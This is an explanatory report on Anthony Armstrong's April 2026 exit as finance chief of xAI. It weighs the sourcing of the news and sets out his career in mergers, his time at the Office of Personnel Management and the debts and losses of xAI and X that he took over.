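# Anthony Armstrong's departure as finance chief of xAI in April 2026

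## What happened in April 2026, and how is it known?

Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker, became chief financial officer of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in October 2025. He also ran the finances of X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, which xAI owned. On 9 April 2026 The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Armstrong had left. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter and described his exit as part of a wave of senior departures. Neither xAI nor SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought xAI two months earlier, appears to have commented publicly on his departure.

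Armstrong joined xAI as chief financial officer (CFO) of an independent company and left as a divisional CFO inside SpaceX. A company's CFO manages its budgets and dealings with investors, closes the books each quarter, works with the auditors, negotiates with lenders and tracks how long the cash will last. When a company plans an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, the CFO also signs the registration document that contains the audited figures. The finance head of a subsidiary, often called a divisional CFO, has the narrower job of keeping that one business's books and reporting to the parent's CFO.

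### The companies and the sequence of events

Musk started SpaceX in 2002 with the long-term goal of colonising Mars. The company launches rockets, works closely with NASA and runs the Starlink satellite internet network, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) ranks it as by far the world's most successful commercial space company. Musk founded the much younger xAI about three years before SpaceX bought it, according to Fortune (2026). Its best-known product is the chatbot Grok. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, with Armstrong among the advisers, and later renamed it X.

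xAI bought X in an all-share deal that took effect on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX then bought xAI, including X, effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised version of its IPO document. People familiar with the second deal put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI, whose finances Armstrong oversaw, as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX.

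xAI has since changed its name, and The Information was calling it SpaceXAI by May 2026. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" (Constantin, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, 2026). Coverage of Armstrong's departure almost always uses the older name, xAI.

The main dates run as follows.

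- 6 October 2025: the Financial Times reports that Musk has made Armstrong CFO of xAI, with responsibility for X's finances too. Reuters' *Musk names veteran banker Anthony Armstrong as xAI finance chief, FT says* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025) have passed the story on by the next day.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI.
- 27 February 2026: The Information updates its organisation chart of the merged company and notes that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's CFO, oversees Armstrong.
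- 1 April 2026: SpaceX files for its IPO confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.
- 9 April 2026: The Information reports Armstrong's departure.
- 7 May 2026: a new version of the organisation chart gives April as the month in which Armstrong left.
- 20 May 2026: SpaceX's IPO filing becomes public.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX's shares begin trading.

Armstrong's exit became known eight days after SpaceX sent its draft accounts to the regulator and about two months before the public could buy its shares.

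### Where the report came from

Theo Wayt, Cory Weinberg and Valida Pau wrote the original article, *SpaceX Woos Investors As C-Suite Shakeups Continue*, for The Information. It mainly reported that large Wall Street fund managers were about to tour SpaceX's launch site in Texas and xAI's data centres in Memphis. Some of those investors had questions about how the rocket and AI businesses would work as one company. The article mentioned Armstrong's departure in one sentence of its opening passage, as a recent sign of change at the company. The reporters had three sources for the tour and two for the departure.

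The reliability of the two anonymous sources depends on who they are, which the article did not specify. Someone in xAI's finance department would know firsthand whether the CFO had gone, while a banker working on the IPO or an investor preparing for the tour might have heard it secondhand. But a named executive's departure is a simple fact that colleagues can hardly miss and a reporter can check with a second person. Reporting of this kind is much more likely to be wrong about motives than about whether a person still has the job.

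Babu relayed the story for Reuters the same day in *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports* and added background, including the reporting line to Johnsen. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, soon followed with its own account and comments from a recruiter. Both attributed the news to The Information and neither added a source who could confirm it, so all three accounts rest on The Information's reporting.

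xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. CFO Dive asked the company to confirm the departure and say whether it had appointed a successor, but got no answer.

That silence is weak evidence either way about whether Armstrong left, because xAI handled his arrival the same way. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported his appointment, citing several unnamed people, and xAI and X did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The appointment turned out to be real. SpaceX, by contrast, announced the February merger in a statement on its website signed by Musk. Armstrong seems to have both joined and left without any such announcement.

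No one seems to have denied that Armstrong left, although Musk has disputed other press reports about his companies. Wallstreetcn's *On the Eve of IPO, SpaceX Invites Top Wall Street Fund Managers* (2026), a second-hand summary of The Information's article published on 10 April, says Musk used X to reject reports of a $2 trillion target valuation for SpaceX. He also replied on X to news that xAI had shelved a water-recycling plant in Memphis. The same summary covers Armstrong's exit and includes no objection from Musk, Armstrong or either company. The lack of a denial adds only a little support, and a denial would have counted for more, because people leave many accurate stories unanswered, and some inaccurate ones.

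The firmest later statement is in the notes to the organisation chart of 7 May, where The Information wrote, without citing sources, that "xAI's CFO Anthony Armstrong left in April." The chart is not independent confirmation, since Wayt compiled it and was also one of the three reporters on the first story. But it shows that the publication stood by its account four weeks later, by which time Armstrong or SpaceX could easily have asked for a correction. Wayt had also been following the post before the exit, and the February version of the chart listed Armstrong in it, under Johnsen. Armstrong's departure is about as certain as it can be without confirmation from the company.

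### Why no company filing recorded it

When the finance chief of a large American company resigns, the public normally learns of it from the company. US securities law requires a short public notice, called a Form 8-K, after certain important events, and Item 5.02 of the form covers the arrival and departure of directors and senior officers. FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* lists the officers whose resignation or termination triggers a notice: the principal executive officer, the president, the principal financial or accounting officer, the principal operating officer, and anyone who performs a similar function. The company must file within four business days, according to Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*.

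Where the duty to file applies, the filing period starts when the person gives notice of a decision to leave, even if the notice is spoken or conditional, according to SEC staff guidance (2017). Discussing a possible resignation does not start it. A company must also file if it removes a principal operating officer's duties but keeps that person employed under the same title, because the staff count this as a "termination".

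None of this applied to Armstrong, for two reasons. The first is that SpaceX was still a private company in April 2026. Submitting a confidential draft registration does not oblige a company to file 8-Ks, and as late as 1 June SpaceX stated in its amended filing that no public market existed for its shares. xAI was also private before the merger, so an earlier departure would not have required an 8-K either.

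The second reason would have applied even if SpaceX had already been listed. Most 8-K items cover events at a company's subsidiaries as well as at the company itself, but SEC staff accept an exception for items that plainly concern only the company that files with the SEC, in this case SpaceX. They count the arrival and departure of directors and senior officers among these items. Johnsen was SpaceX's principal financial officer, while Armstrong was finance chief of xAI, a subsidiary.

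Item 5.02 also covers "named executive officers", the executives whose pay the company had to disclose in its most recent filing that required pay figures. These could in principle include a subsidiary's finance chief, but SpaceX had published no such filing by 9 April, and its IPO document appeared only after Armstrong had gone. A listed SpaceX would have had to report Johnsen's resignation within days, but probably not Armstrong's departure.

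A notice would have given the date, because the rule requires the company to say when a resignation takes effect, but it might have revealed little else. Audit Analytics found that how much companies disclose beyond such basics varies greatly, particularly for executive departures.

The IPO document mentions staff changes only in general terms. In the section on risks, SpaceX wrote that it continued to undertake "changes in personnel", along with reorganisations and other measures to integrate its AI business, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. That wording could cover Armstrong's exit or dozens of others.

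### What remains unknown

Armstrong's last day at work is not public. Armstrong was still in the post on 27 February, as far as Wayt knew, and had left it by 9 April, when the first report appeared. The Information's chart puts the departure in April, which would narrow it to the first nine days of the month. That range may be too exact, because executives often stop working before they formally leave or stay on the payroll afterwards, and the chart could be giving the month in which the news came out.

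It is also unclear whether Armstrong resigned or Musk's companies dismissed him. The original article used the word "departure", which fits either. In later accounts, Babu wrote that Armstrong had departed the company, while CFO Dive wrote that he had left his role, which would allow for another position with Musk. Both were working from the same report, so the difference is probably one of phrasing. Other exits around that time do not settle the question, because they were of both kinds. In May The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left the Grok teams since the merger, a total that included layoffs, firings and voluntary departures.

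No account mentions severance pay, a continuing advisory role or any shares that Armstrong held or gave up, though the terms of his departure may have involved a good deal of money. Senior staff at private companies commonly receive part of their pay in shares that they lose if they leave too early, and Armstrong left about nine weeks before SpaceX's shares began trading. CFO Dive reported that Johnsen, after 15 years at SpaceX, owned more than 9 million shares, and that the closing price on the first day took Johnsen's net worth to about $1.4 billion. Armstrong had been at xAI for six months and is very unlikely to have held a stake that large.

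## Who is Anthony Armstrong, and why was he chosen?

Armstrong worked on mergers for most of his career, and published accounts list no earlier post as a chief financial officer. Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have explained the choice publicly, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from Armstrong's record, the two vacancies he filled and the Financial Times' report of the appointment.

### A career in mergers

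Armstrong has a bachelor's degree from Colorado State University and an MBA from Northwestern. He began at the investment bank Bowles Hollowell Conner and later joined Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, which merged with Credit Suisse First Boston in 2000, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk names Anthony Armstrong as xAI’s new CFO* (2025). At Credit Suisse he led work on mergers and acquisitions (M&A) in the western Americas from Los Angeles. EMEA Finance reported in March 2009 that the bank had made him head of M&A for the Middle East and North Africa, based in Dubai.

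A year later, in 2010, one of the bank's clients, the Qatari state investment arm Qatar Holding, hired Armstrong, and he oversaw its purchase of the London department store Harrods, according to the Financial Times' *Qatar has credit in the bank* (2011). Credit Suisse advised on the deal. The price was $2.3 billion, according to the Revolving Door Project's *DOGE Agent* (2025), a watchdog group's critical profile of Armstrong. The profile faults him and his team for missing or dismissing allegations of sexual assault against the store's owner, Mohamed Al-Fayed, some of which were public by then. But the experts it quotes, from a 2024 BBC report, were judging Qatar's checks on the deal as a whole, and the profile offers no evidence of what Armstrong knew.

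Armstrong was back at Credit Suisse by July 2011 as co-head of M&A for the Americas, and he joined Morgan Stanley in October 2015 as global head of technology M&A, according to *Anthony Armstrong*, an entry in Comparably's online database of company profiles. Readers can suggest corrections to the database, so the exact months may be unreliable, but other accounts also date the Morgan Stanley move to 2015. CFO Dive's April 2026 article gives 2025, which must be a mistake, because Armstrong was at Morgan Stanley working for Musk by 2022 and CFO Dive itself had given the year as 2015 in October 2025.

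While there, he also advised the games company Activision Blizzard on its sale to Microsoft and worked on Broadcom's purchase of the software company VMware, according to the Revolving Door Project. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, sued unsuccessfully to block the Microsoft deal and investigated the Broadcom deal, which eventually went through. Both deals were large, slow and at real risk of collapse, as was the purchase of Twitter.

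### What Armstrong did in the Twitter purchase

A bank that advises the buyer in a merger estimates what the target is worth and how much the client can afford to bid. It then works out how to pay, approaches lenders and other investors, and negotiates with the target's bankers while the lawyers draft the contract. Its bankers study the target's accounts but do not prepare them, and their work normally ends when the deal closes.

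Banks that advise on a deal usually earn most of their fee only if it closes. These fees have traditionally been 1% to 3% of the deal's value, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman, Morgan Stanley Lead Six Banks Sharing Twitter Deal Fees* (2022). Even at 1% of Twitter's $44 billion price, the six banks on the two sides would have shared $440 million.

Morgan Stanley was Musk's lead adviser on the purchase of Twitter. The Deal's *Deal Diary* names three of its bankers on the deal: Michael Grimes, Armstrong and Owen O'Keeffe. Under the plan announced in April 2022, banks would lend $25.5 billion and Musk would put in another $21 billion. Twitter would owe $13 billion of the bank debt, and Musk's side would owe the other $12.5 billion, secured on part of his stake in Tesla. Morgan Stanley had pledged up to $5.5 billion of the financing, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley, BofA subpoenaed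 by Twitter in Musk fight*, so it stood to become a large creditor of Twitter or of Musk, its own client.

On 13 May Musk tweeted that the Twitter deal was "temporarily on hold". Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, testified almost four years later that the team had kept working on it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tweet on Pausing Twitter Deal Was Frustration, Adviser Says* (2026). Musk then tried to cancel the purchase, and Twitter sued in Delaware to make him complete it, demanding records from Morgan Stanley and other banks. He gave in and paid the full price because, he said, his lawyers expected him to lose before a judge they considered biased against him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Judge’s Bias Forced Him to Close Twitter Buyout* (2026). The purchase closed on 27 October 2022, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Elon Musk $13.2 billion Twitter acquisition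 financing*.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Armstrong's own work. According to Euromoney's *Verbal tipping with Elon Musk*, text messages that a court released during the dispute show Musk relying on Grimes, Morgan Stanley's head of technology investment banking. Three days after the announcement, Musk told Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, that the bank's whole deal team was "truly excellent". Armstrong was clearly a senior member of that team, but no public account credits him with a particular decision about the price, the loans or the dispute.

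### Three months in government

Armstrong next worked with Musk in Washington. In January 2025 Musk began leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Armstrong became a senior adviser at one of DOGE's first bases, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is the government's human resources department. OPM holds detailed records on 2.1 million federal workers and the email addresses of nearly all of them, according to Bennett's *This Obscure Office Is at the Center of Elon Musk’s Efforts* (2025). Brian Bjelde, a human resources executive from SpaceX, was also a senior adviser there, and Amanda Scales, formerly of xAI, was chief of staff.

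The work focused on cutting staff. The day after the inauguration, Armstrong told OPM's career employees that the goal was "to reduce the footprint of the federal workforce" and that their agency would serve as a model, according to a former employee who was in the room and spoke to CNN for Marsh's *‘It’s the shadow OPM’*. The former employee also said that Bjelde told managers ten days later to plan to cut 70% of their staff. OPM also emailed federal workers an offer to resign and stay on the payroll until September. In February it emailed them again to ask for five things they had accomplished in the past week.

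Armstrong seems to have had more authority than his title of adviser implies. Two people told Reuters that Musk's allies, including Armstrong, informally oversaw the agency while its acting director, Chuck Ezell, nominally led it, according to The Standard's *White House installs Trump loyalists at federal HR agency*. Ezell said in a statement for the same story that the measures were taken under his own leadership. The Revolving Door Project quotes The New York Times as calling Armstrong the "most empowered" of Musk's allies there, but adds that his specific duties were unclear. None of these accounts links him to the mass emails.

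OPM later confirmed to NOTUS, a Washington news site, that Armstrong had left in April 2025. What he did between then and joining xAI is not public. Judging by the available descriptions, the government job gave him practice in cutting costs quickly and against resistance, but little in financial management. It also kept him close to Musk, and the Financial Times listed the period among those in which he became a key lieutenant.

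### The two vacancies

xAI had lost its previous finance chief after about three months. Mike Liberatore joined in April 2025 and left in late July, as Estrada reported in *The exit of Elon Musk’s xAI CFO is the latest example* (2025). Liberatore had a more conventional background for the job: almost nine years at Airbnb, ending as vice-president of finance and corporate development, several posts as CFO of a business unit, and earlier work at Intel, eBay and PayPal.

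Liberatore also raised a lot of money quickly. Morgan Stanley arranged $5 billion of debt for xAI in June 2025, and the company also sold $5 billion of shares, nearly half of them to SpaceX, according to Verdict. xAI expanded its data centres in the same months.

The reasons for Liberatore's departure were unknown when the news came out in September. A month later the Financial Times reported clashes with members of Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and aggressive financial targets. Tanna's summary of that report for Reuters gives no details of either. The dispute over structure might have concerned how xAI and X fitted together after their merger. Disputes over targets are part of a CFO's job, since the CFO has to defend the forecasts to lenders and investors. The story came from unnamed sources, and Liberatore does not appear to have given a public account.

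By then Liberatore had joined a rival, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires xAI's Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk's Firm* (2025) reported that he started on 16 September as business finance officer, overseeing billions of dollars of spending on AI infrastructure and reporting to the CFO, Sarah Friar. Friar held the top finance job, although CFO Dive wrote that Liberatore had taken it.

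Other senior people left Musk's companies that summer. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned in July, and xAI lost its general counsel, Robert Keele, and a co-founder, Igor Babuschkin. Michael Morris, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that turnover among Musk's direct reports at Tesla was 44%, compared with about 9% at Meta, Amazon and Netflix. Tesla is a different business, and the figure is little help in explaining any one exit, but anyone considering the xAI post in August 2025 had reason to expect a short stay.

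The vacancy at X seems to have arisen differently. Mahmoud Reza Banki had joined as CFO in November 2024 from the same job at the streaming service Tubi, as Shao reported in *Elon Musk’s X names former Tubi executive Banki as new CFO* (2024). Banki confirmed the exit on LinkedIn on 9 October 2025, three days after the Financial Times story. The post pointed to improvements at X and progress with the merger, and included the line "my job is done here", according to Malik's *Elon Musk’s Finance Chief At X Confirms Exit* (2025). Executives seldom complain in farewell posts, so the statement proves little by itself, but it fits the circumstances because xAI had owned X for six months, and with one finance chief over both businesses, Banki no longer had a separate job to do.

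### One post over two companies

Armstrong had been working with xAI for several weeks before the company formally appointed him in early October, the Financial Times reported. National Technology News' *xAI and X appoint Anthony Armstrong as finance chief*, which retells that report, adds that an xAI logo had appeared beside his name on X, where companies use such badges to mark their staff. His role during those weeks is unclear. He may have been acting CFO, or an adviser whom Musk was trying out. xAI seems to have gone about two months without a permanent finance chief while discussing a funding round that would value it at around $200 billion.

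The job combined two different tasks. Armstrong had to find money for xAI, which was losing about $1 billion a month by Bloomberg's estimate at the time. X, an older business, had lost many advertisers after Musk relaxed its content rules, and it still carried debt from the 2022 purchase. The Financial Times reported that Armstrong was responsible for what Bloomberg described as nursing X back to financial health.

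### The case for a banker, and the case against

Shawn Cole, president of the executive search firm Cowen Partners, thought the choice made sense. In comments to CFO Dive in October 2025, Cole expected Armstrong to spend his time raising large sums, repairing X's balance sheet and spending heavily on AI infrastructure. Cole also said that Musk likes to buy and expand companies with borrowed money, which made an investment banker "an even more logical choice". Cole was commenting as an outsider and gave no sign of knowing how Musk had made the decision.

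Fundraising is a sound but incomplete reason for choosing Armstrong. A company that spends much more than it earns has to keep persuading investors and lenders, and Armstrong had worked among them for decades. He knew how banks divide up a large loan and what they ask for in return, and he came from the bank that had arranged xAI's debt that June. But Liberatore, whose background was in corporate finance departments, had helped to raise $10 billion in less than four months, almost a quarter of it from SpaceX. Investors in xAI were betting largely on Musk, so it seems unlikely that the company needed a banker as CFO to get their attention, although one might have secured better terms.

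Trust probably mattered more. Cole saw a pattern of Musk promoting dealmakers from his own network, especially those who have "already executed for him". By then, Armstrong had worked with Musk on a hostile, chaotic takeover and in a contentious government job. The previous CFO had reportedly fallen out with the inner circle within months, so Musk had an obvious reason to want someone who already belonged to it.

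Armstrong's closeness to Musk could have made him less willing to challenge Musk, since a close associate may be reluctant to call a forecast unrealistic. It could also have made him a stronger check, since a close associate may be the only person at the company who can do so without losing his job. Nothing public shows how Armstrong handled such disagreements.

He also had some knowledge of X. As Musk's adviser in 2022, he would have studied Twitter's revenue, costs and contracts under its previous management, and he understood the loans that paid for the company. But by October 2025 X had a new owner, far fewer of its old advertisers and a different sales pitch, so he would have had to relearn much of the business.

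The main weakness in Armstrong's record was accounting and financial control. Merger bankers check other companies' books, but they do not close them each quarter or control who can approve a large payment. Armstrong had advised on many companies' accounts and had worked for a buyer, Qatar Holding, but there is no record of him managing a company's finance department. Liberatore and Banki had both been CFOs before joining Musk's companies.

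Cole acknowledged that many companies were going "back to basics" and hiring CFOs who had run operations or qualified as accountants, but considered the AI industry an exception because it was still in a bull market and prized people who could finance infrastructure. The case for Armstrong therefore depends on what xAI needed most at the time. While the company was private and relied on new investment, it could put a dealmaker in charge of finance and leave the accounting to a capable chief accountant. Accounting experience matters more once outside shareholders and a regulator expect audited accounts every year. A company that had just merged with another, and replaced two finance chiefs with one, also had more accounting to sort out than most.

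## What finances did he take over?

Armstrong took over the finances of X, an older business with steady revenue and heavy debts, and xAI, a new one that spent far more than it earned. X still sold well over $1 billion of advertising a year, but it owed about $12.5 billion, nearly all of it from Musk's purchase of Twitter. xAI had sales of about $100 million a quarter and was building very large data centres in Memphis. The audited figures for both come from SpaceX's IPO filing.

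### The combined accounts of xAI and X

SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI segment for every year from 2023, although the two mergers that joined the three companies came after 2024. Because Musk controlled all three, the accounts present past results as if the companies had always been together. The segment's figures for 2023 and 2024 mostly reflect X, which brought in substantially all of its revenue in those two years.

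| AI segment, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 |
| of which advertising | 2,323 | 1,728 | 1,844 |
| of which subscriptions, data licensing and other | 638 | 892 | 1,357 |
| Research and development | 186 | 1,176 | 5,064 |
| Write-down of the Twitter brand | 3,775 | 0 | 0 |
| Other operating costs | 2,973 | 3,005 | 4,492 |
| Operating loss | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 |
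| Capital expenditure | 463 | 5,633 | 12,727 |

An operating loss is the amount by which a business's running costs exceed its revenue, before interest and tax. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and it does not count as an operating cost in the year of purchase.

The largest cost in 2023 was a non-cash write-down of $3,775 million on the Twitter brand, which lost most of its use when Musk renamed Twitter as X that July. Without the write-down, the segment's operating loss would have been only $198 million. The apparent improvement in 2024 is therefore misleading. Excluding the write-down, the loss grew almost eightfold, because revenue fell by $341 million while xAI, then in its first full year, increased research and development costs by $990 million.

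The operating loss quadrupled in 2025. Research and development expenses rose by another $3,888 million, which accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in the loss. SpaceX attributes $1,673 million of that rise to extra depreciation on GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), $1,440 million to data centres and rented computing power, and $775 million to staff and overheads.

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years the company expects to use it, and SpaceX depreciates its servers over five to six years. If xAI buys $10 billion of servers, it spends the cash more or less at once but records only about $1.7 billion to $2 billion of the cost in each of the following years. The segment's capital expenditure in 2025 was about four times its revenue. Most of that spending had yet to appear in the operating loss, so losses were likely to keep rising even if xAI stopped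 building, unless revenue grew quickly.

The segment also recorded $487 million of restructuring charges in 2025, mostly to settle with former Twitter employees over the job cuts of 2022, during Musk's early months at the company. Legal expenses rose by $189 million. Pay for staff outside research, such as those in sales, finance and administration, rose by $519 million as the AI business expanded.

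Armstrong held the post for only the last three months of 2025, so he could not have prevented most of that year's loss. But the loss was growing when he arrived. It was $936 million in the first quarter and about $1.5 billion in the second, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). That leaves about $3.9 billion for the second half of the year.

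### X's lost advertising

Advertising was still the segment's largest source of revenue in 2025. X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, about a quarter of the previous year's total, which SpaceX attributes to the loss of advertising partners. Growth in subscriptions and data sales offset less than half of the fall. Advertising revenue rose by $116 million in 2025 but was still 21% below its 2023 level.

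The decline since Musk bought the company is larger than these figures show, because many advertisers had left before 2023. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) compares the segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, $818 million, with Twitter's revenue alone in the quarter before the purchase. The newer figure is about a third lower, even though it includes everything xAI sold.

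This revenue was also hard to rely on. Advertisers on X typically buy under short contracts that they can cancel. They spend most in the last quarter of the year and least in the first, so Armstrong started at the beginning of X's strongest quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, advertising revenue was $100 million lower than a year earlier. SpaceX blames the drop on a rebuild of X's advertising system that briefly disrupted sales.

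Subscriptions were growing faster. X and Grok together brought in $365 million more from subscribers in 2025 than in 2024. Most subscribers still paid for X, however. Of the segment's about 4.9 million paying subscribers at the end of 2025, only about 0.9 million had bought one of Grok's own plans.

### Why Bloomberg's figures look so different

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported much lower revenue, based on internal documents it had seen. xAI had revenue of $107 million and a net loss, after interest, tax and all other items, of $1.46 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025, according to *Musk’s xAI reports $1.46bn quarterly loss*, The Irish Times' version of the story. The quarter ended six days before the Financial Times reported Armstrong's appointment, so these figures are the closest guide to xAI's finances when he took over.

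The quarterly revenue of $107 million in Bloomberg's documents comes to $428 million a year, far below the $3,201 million in SpaceX's audited accounts for the AI segment in 2025. The documents probably covered the AI company alone and left out X, although Bloomberg does not state this.

When SpaceX reported its results for the September quarter of 2026, it put its AI segment's revenue for the same quarter of 2025 at $813 million, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That is more than seven times Bloomberg's figure of $107 million for the same three months. Bloomberg's figure cannot include X's advertising revenue, which alone averaged about $461 million a quarter in 2025.

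The growth rates also fit a small, fast-growing AI business alongside a much larger, slower-growing X. xAI's revenue nearly doubled from the June quarter to the September quarter, according to The Irish Times, which means it rose by about $50 million. Engadget puts the whole segment's June-quarter revenue at $737 million, so the segment grew by only about 10%, or $76 million.

Subtracting xAI's $107 million from the segment's $813 million gives an estimate of about $706 million for X. Any payments between the two businesses, for example for the use of X's posts to train Grok, would count in their separate accounts but cancel out in the combined ones. It is also unclear which business counted the revenue when someone bought an X subscription partly to use Grok. Neither problem is likely to change the conclusion that Bloomberg's revenue figure leaves out X.

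The same is probably true of the net loss, since it came from the same documents. The evidence is in the figures for EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The Irish Times gives xAI an EBITDA loss of $2.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, but SpaceX gives the whole segment an adjusted EBITDA loss of only $1.24 billion for the full year. SpaceX's figure excludes share-based pay and restructuring, but xAI's share-based pay was less than $160 million in those nine months, far too little to explain the gap. Unless the two sets of accounts treat other costs very differently, X must have had positive EBITDA, perhaps more than $1 billion over the year.

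Bloomberg's figures are unaudited, but unlike SpaceX's segment accounts, they separate xAI from X. xAI had told investors in June 2025 that it hoped for $500 million of revenue that year. By the end of September it had brought in a little over $200 million, so it needed almost $300 million in the last quarter, close to three times its third-quarter revenue. Its EBITDA loss for the nine months had already passed the $2.2 billion it had projected for the full year. Armstrong therefore inherited revenue and loss forecasts that xAI was missing. His predecessor had reportedly left the job after clashes over financial targets.

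Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the product, rose from $14 million in the June quarter to $63 million in the September quarter. September-quarter sales were $107 million, so Grok was earning a reasonable margin. The losses came mainly from developing new models and running the data centres that train them.

xAI also spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, or almost $870 million a month. Bloomberg's estimate from the time of Armstrong's appointment, that xAI was losing about $1 billion a month, is closer to this figure than to the net loss, which was a little under $490 million a month in the September quarter. For a finance chief, the cash figure is the more urgent of the two. The $10 billion that xAI had raised in June would have lasted less than a year at that rate, and the company raised much more after October.

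The AI segment has changed so much since then that its recent results are a poor guide to the business Armstrong joined. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the September quarter of 2026 and now leases computing capacity to Google and to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The segment had almost no income from such leases in October 2025.

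### The loans on X

X's debts dated back to the bank loans that financed the Twitter purchase in October 2022. SpaceX lists a term loan of $6.705 billion, two bridge loans of $3 billion each, and a $500 million credit line that X could draw on if it needed cash. A term loan is a fixed sum that the borrower repays by a set date, while a bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing.

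All of X's main loans were secured against almost everything it owned, so the lenders could seize those assets if X failed to pay. The assets had a book value of $42.1 billion at the end of 2025, but that is no guide to what lenders could get in a forced sale.

X replaced the bridge loans before Armstrong arrived. In February 2025 it borrowed $4,741 million under a new term loan, called B-3, to repay all of the first bridge loan and $1,775 million of the second. In April it borrowed another $1,225 million and repaid the rest. The new loan totaled $5,966 million, exactly the amount outstanding on the two old ones, so X had changed the terms of its debt without reducing it.

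The B-3 loan had better terms than the bridge loans it replaced. Its interest rate was fixed at 9.5%, while the bridge loans had floating rates, set at a margin above SOFR, a US overnight lending rate used as the benchmark for many company loans. The margins rose by half a percentage point every three months, but the total rate was capped at 9.5% on one loan and 13% on the other. Both rates had very probably reached their caps by early 2025, in which case the exchange saved X about $105 million a year. It did not give X more time to repay, because the B-3 loan was due in October 2029 and the bridge loans would have converted automatically into longer-term loans due in October 2029 and October 2030.

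The original term loan, known as B-1, stayed in place. X paid interest on it at 6.5 percentage points above SOFR and repaid only about $17 million of the principal each quarter, so it still owed about $6.5 billion when Armstrong started. SpaceX puts the loan's effective interest rate at 12.4% at the end of 2025, counting the fees X paid to arrange it.

X had given up its $500 million credit line in the February refinancing. If advertising fell sharply again, X would have had no bank credit to draw on and would have needed help from xAI or Musk.

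### xAI's own borrowing

The $5 billion that Morgan Stanley arranged for xAI in June 2025 came in three parts. xAI sold $3 billion of secured notes, which investors can trade, at a fixed rate of 12.5%. It also took out two $1 billion term loans, one at the same fixed rate and the other at a floating rate of 7.25 percentage points above SOFR. All three were due in June 2030.

These rates show how risky lenders thought xAI was. Four months earlier, SpaceX had signed a credit agreement that let it borrow up to $1.5 billion unsecured at no more than 1.25 points above SOFR. xAI was paying six points more than that maximum on its floating-rate loan, even though the loan was secured.

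The table lists the main loans as they stood when Armstrong took over. SpaceX gives balances for the end of December 2025, so the B-1 figure here is SpaceX's balance plus one quarterly repayment. Interest on the two floating-rate loans is calculated using a SOFR of 4%, close to its level that autumn.

| Loan | Owed, October 2025 | Interest rate | Due | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X B-1 term loan | about $6,520m | SOFR + 6.5% | October 2029 | about $685m |
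| X B-3 term loan | $5,966m | 9.5% fixed | October 2029 | $567m |
| xAI secured notes | $3,000m | 12.5% fixed | June 2030 | $375m |
| xAI fixed-rate term loan | about $1,000m | 12.5% fixed | June 2030 | $125m |
| xAI floating-rate term loan | about $1,000m | SOFR + 7.25% | June 2030 | about $113m |
| Twitter notes from before the purchase | $27m | 3.875% and 5% fixed | 2027 and 2030 | about $1m |

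The total was about $17.5 billion. The last line is what remained of $1.7 billion of notes that Twitter sold before the purchase. The company bought back nearly all of them in November 2022. xAI also had a $150 million credit line, which it used to back letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay a third party). It borrowed nothing on the line in 2025.

### What the interest cost

The interest rate was 12.5% on $4 billion of xAI's debt, which comes to $500 million a year. That was about 16% of the AI segment's 2025 revenue, a heavy but not impossible charge for one group of loans.

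The $500 million a year looks much worse against xAI's own sales. It comes to $125 million a quarter, which was more than xAI's revenue in the September quarter and about twice its gross profit. The annual figure also equaled the revenue xAI had hoped to make in 2025.

xAI's own sales are probably the fairer yardstick. X was not among the companies that guaranteed xAI's loans, and X's lenders already had first claim on X's assets. Secured loan agreements also commonly limit how much cash a borrower can pass to its parent or sister companies. Armstrong ran the finances of both businesses, but he may not have been free to use X's advertising money to pay xAI's lenders.

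X's two large loans cost about $1.25 billion a year in interest, against revenue of roughly $2.8 billion. In 2023, when the segment was almost entirely X, its adjusted EBITDA was $1.22 billion. X could probably come close to covering the interest on its own debt, but it could not have financed xAI's data centres as well.

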